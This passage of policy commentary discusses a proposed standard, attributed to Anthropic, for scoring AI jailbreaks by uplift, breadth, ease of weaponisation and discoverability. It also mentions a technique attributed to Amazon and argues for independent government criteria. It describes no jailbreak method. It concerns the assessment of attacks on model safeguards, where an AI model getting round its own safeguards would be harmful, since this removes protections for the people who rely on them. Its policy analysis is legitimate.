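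A published standard would have removed much of the arbitrariness without slowing anyone down. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. An agency could run that comparison in a day or two. Anthropic has an obvious stake in the criteria, so the government would need its own version. Someone outside the agency would also need to be able to check that officials applied it honestly, and applied it to other developers too.
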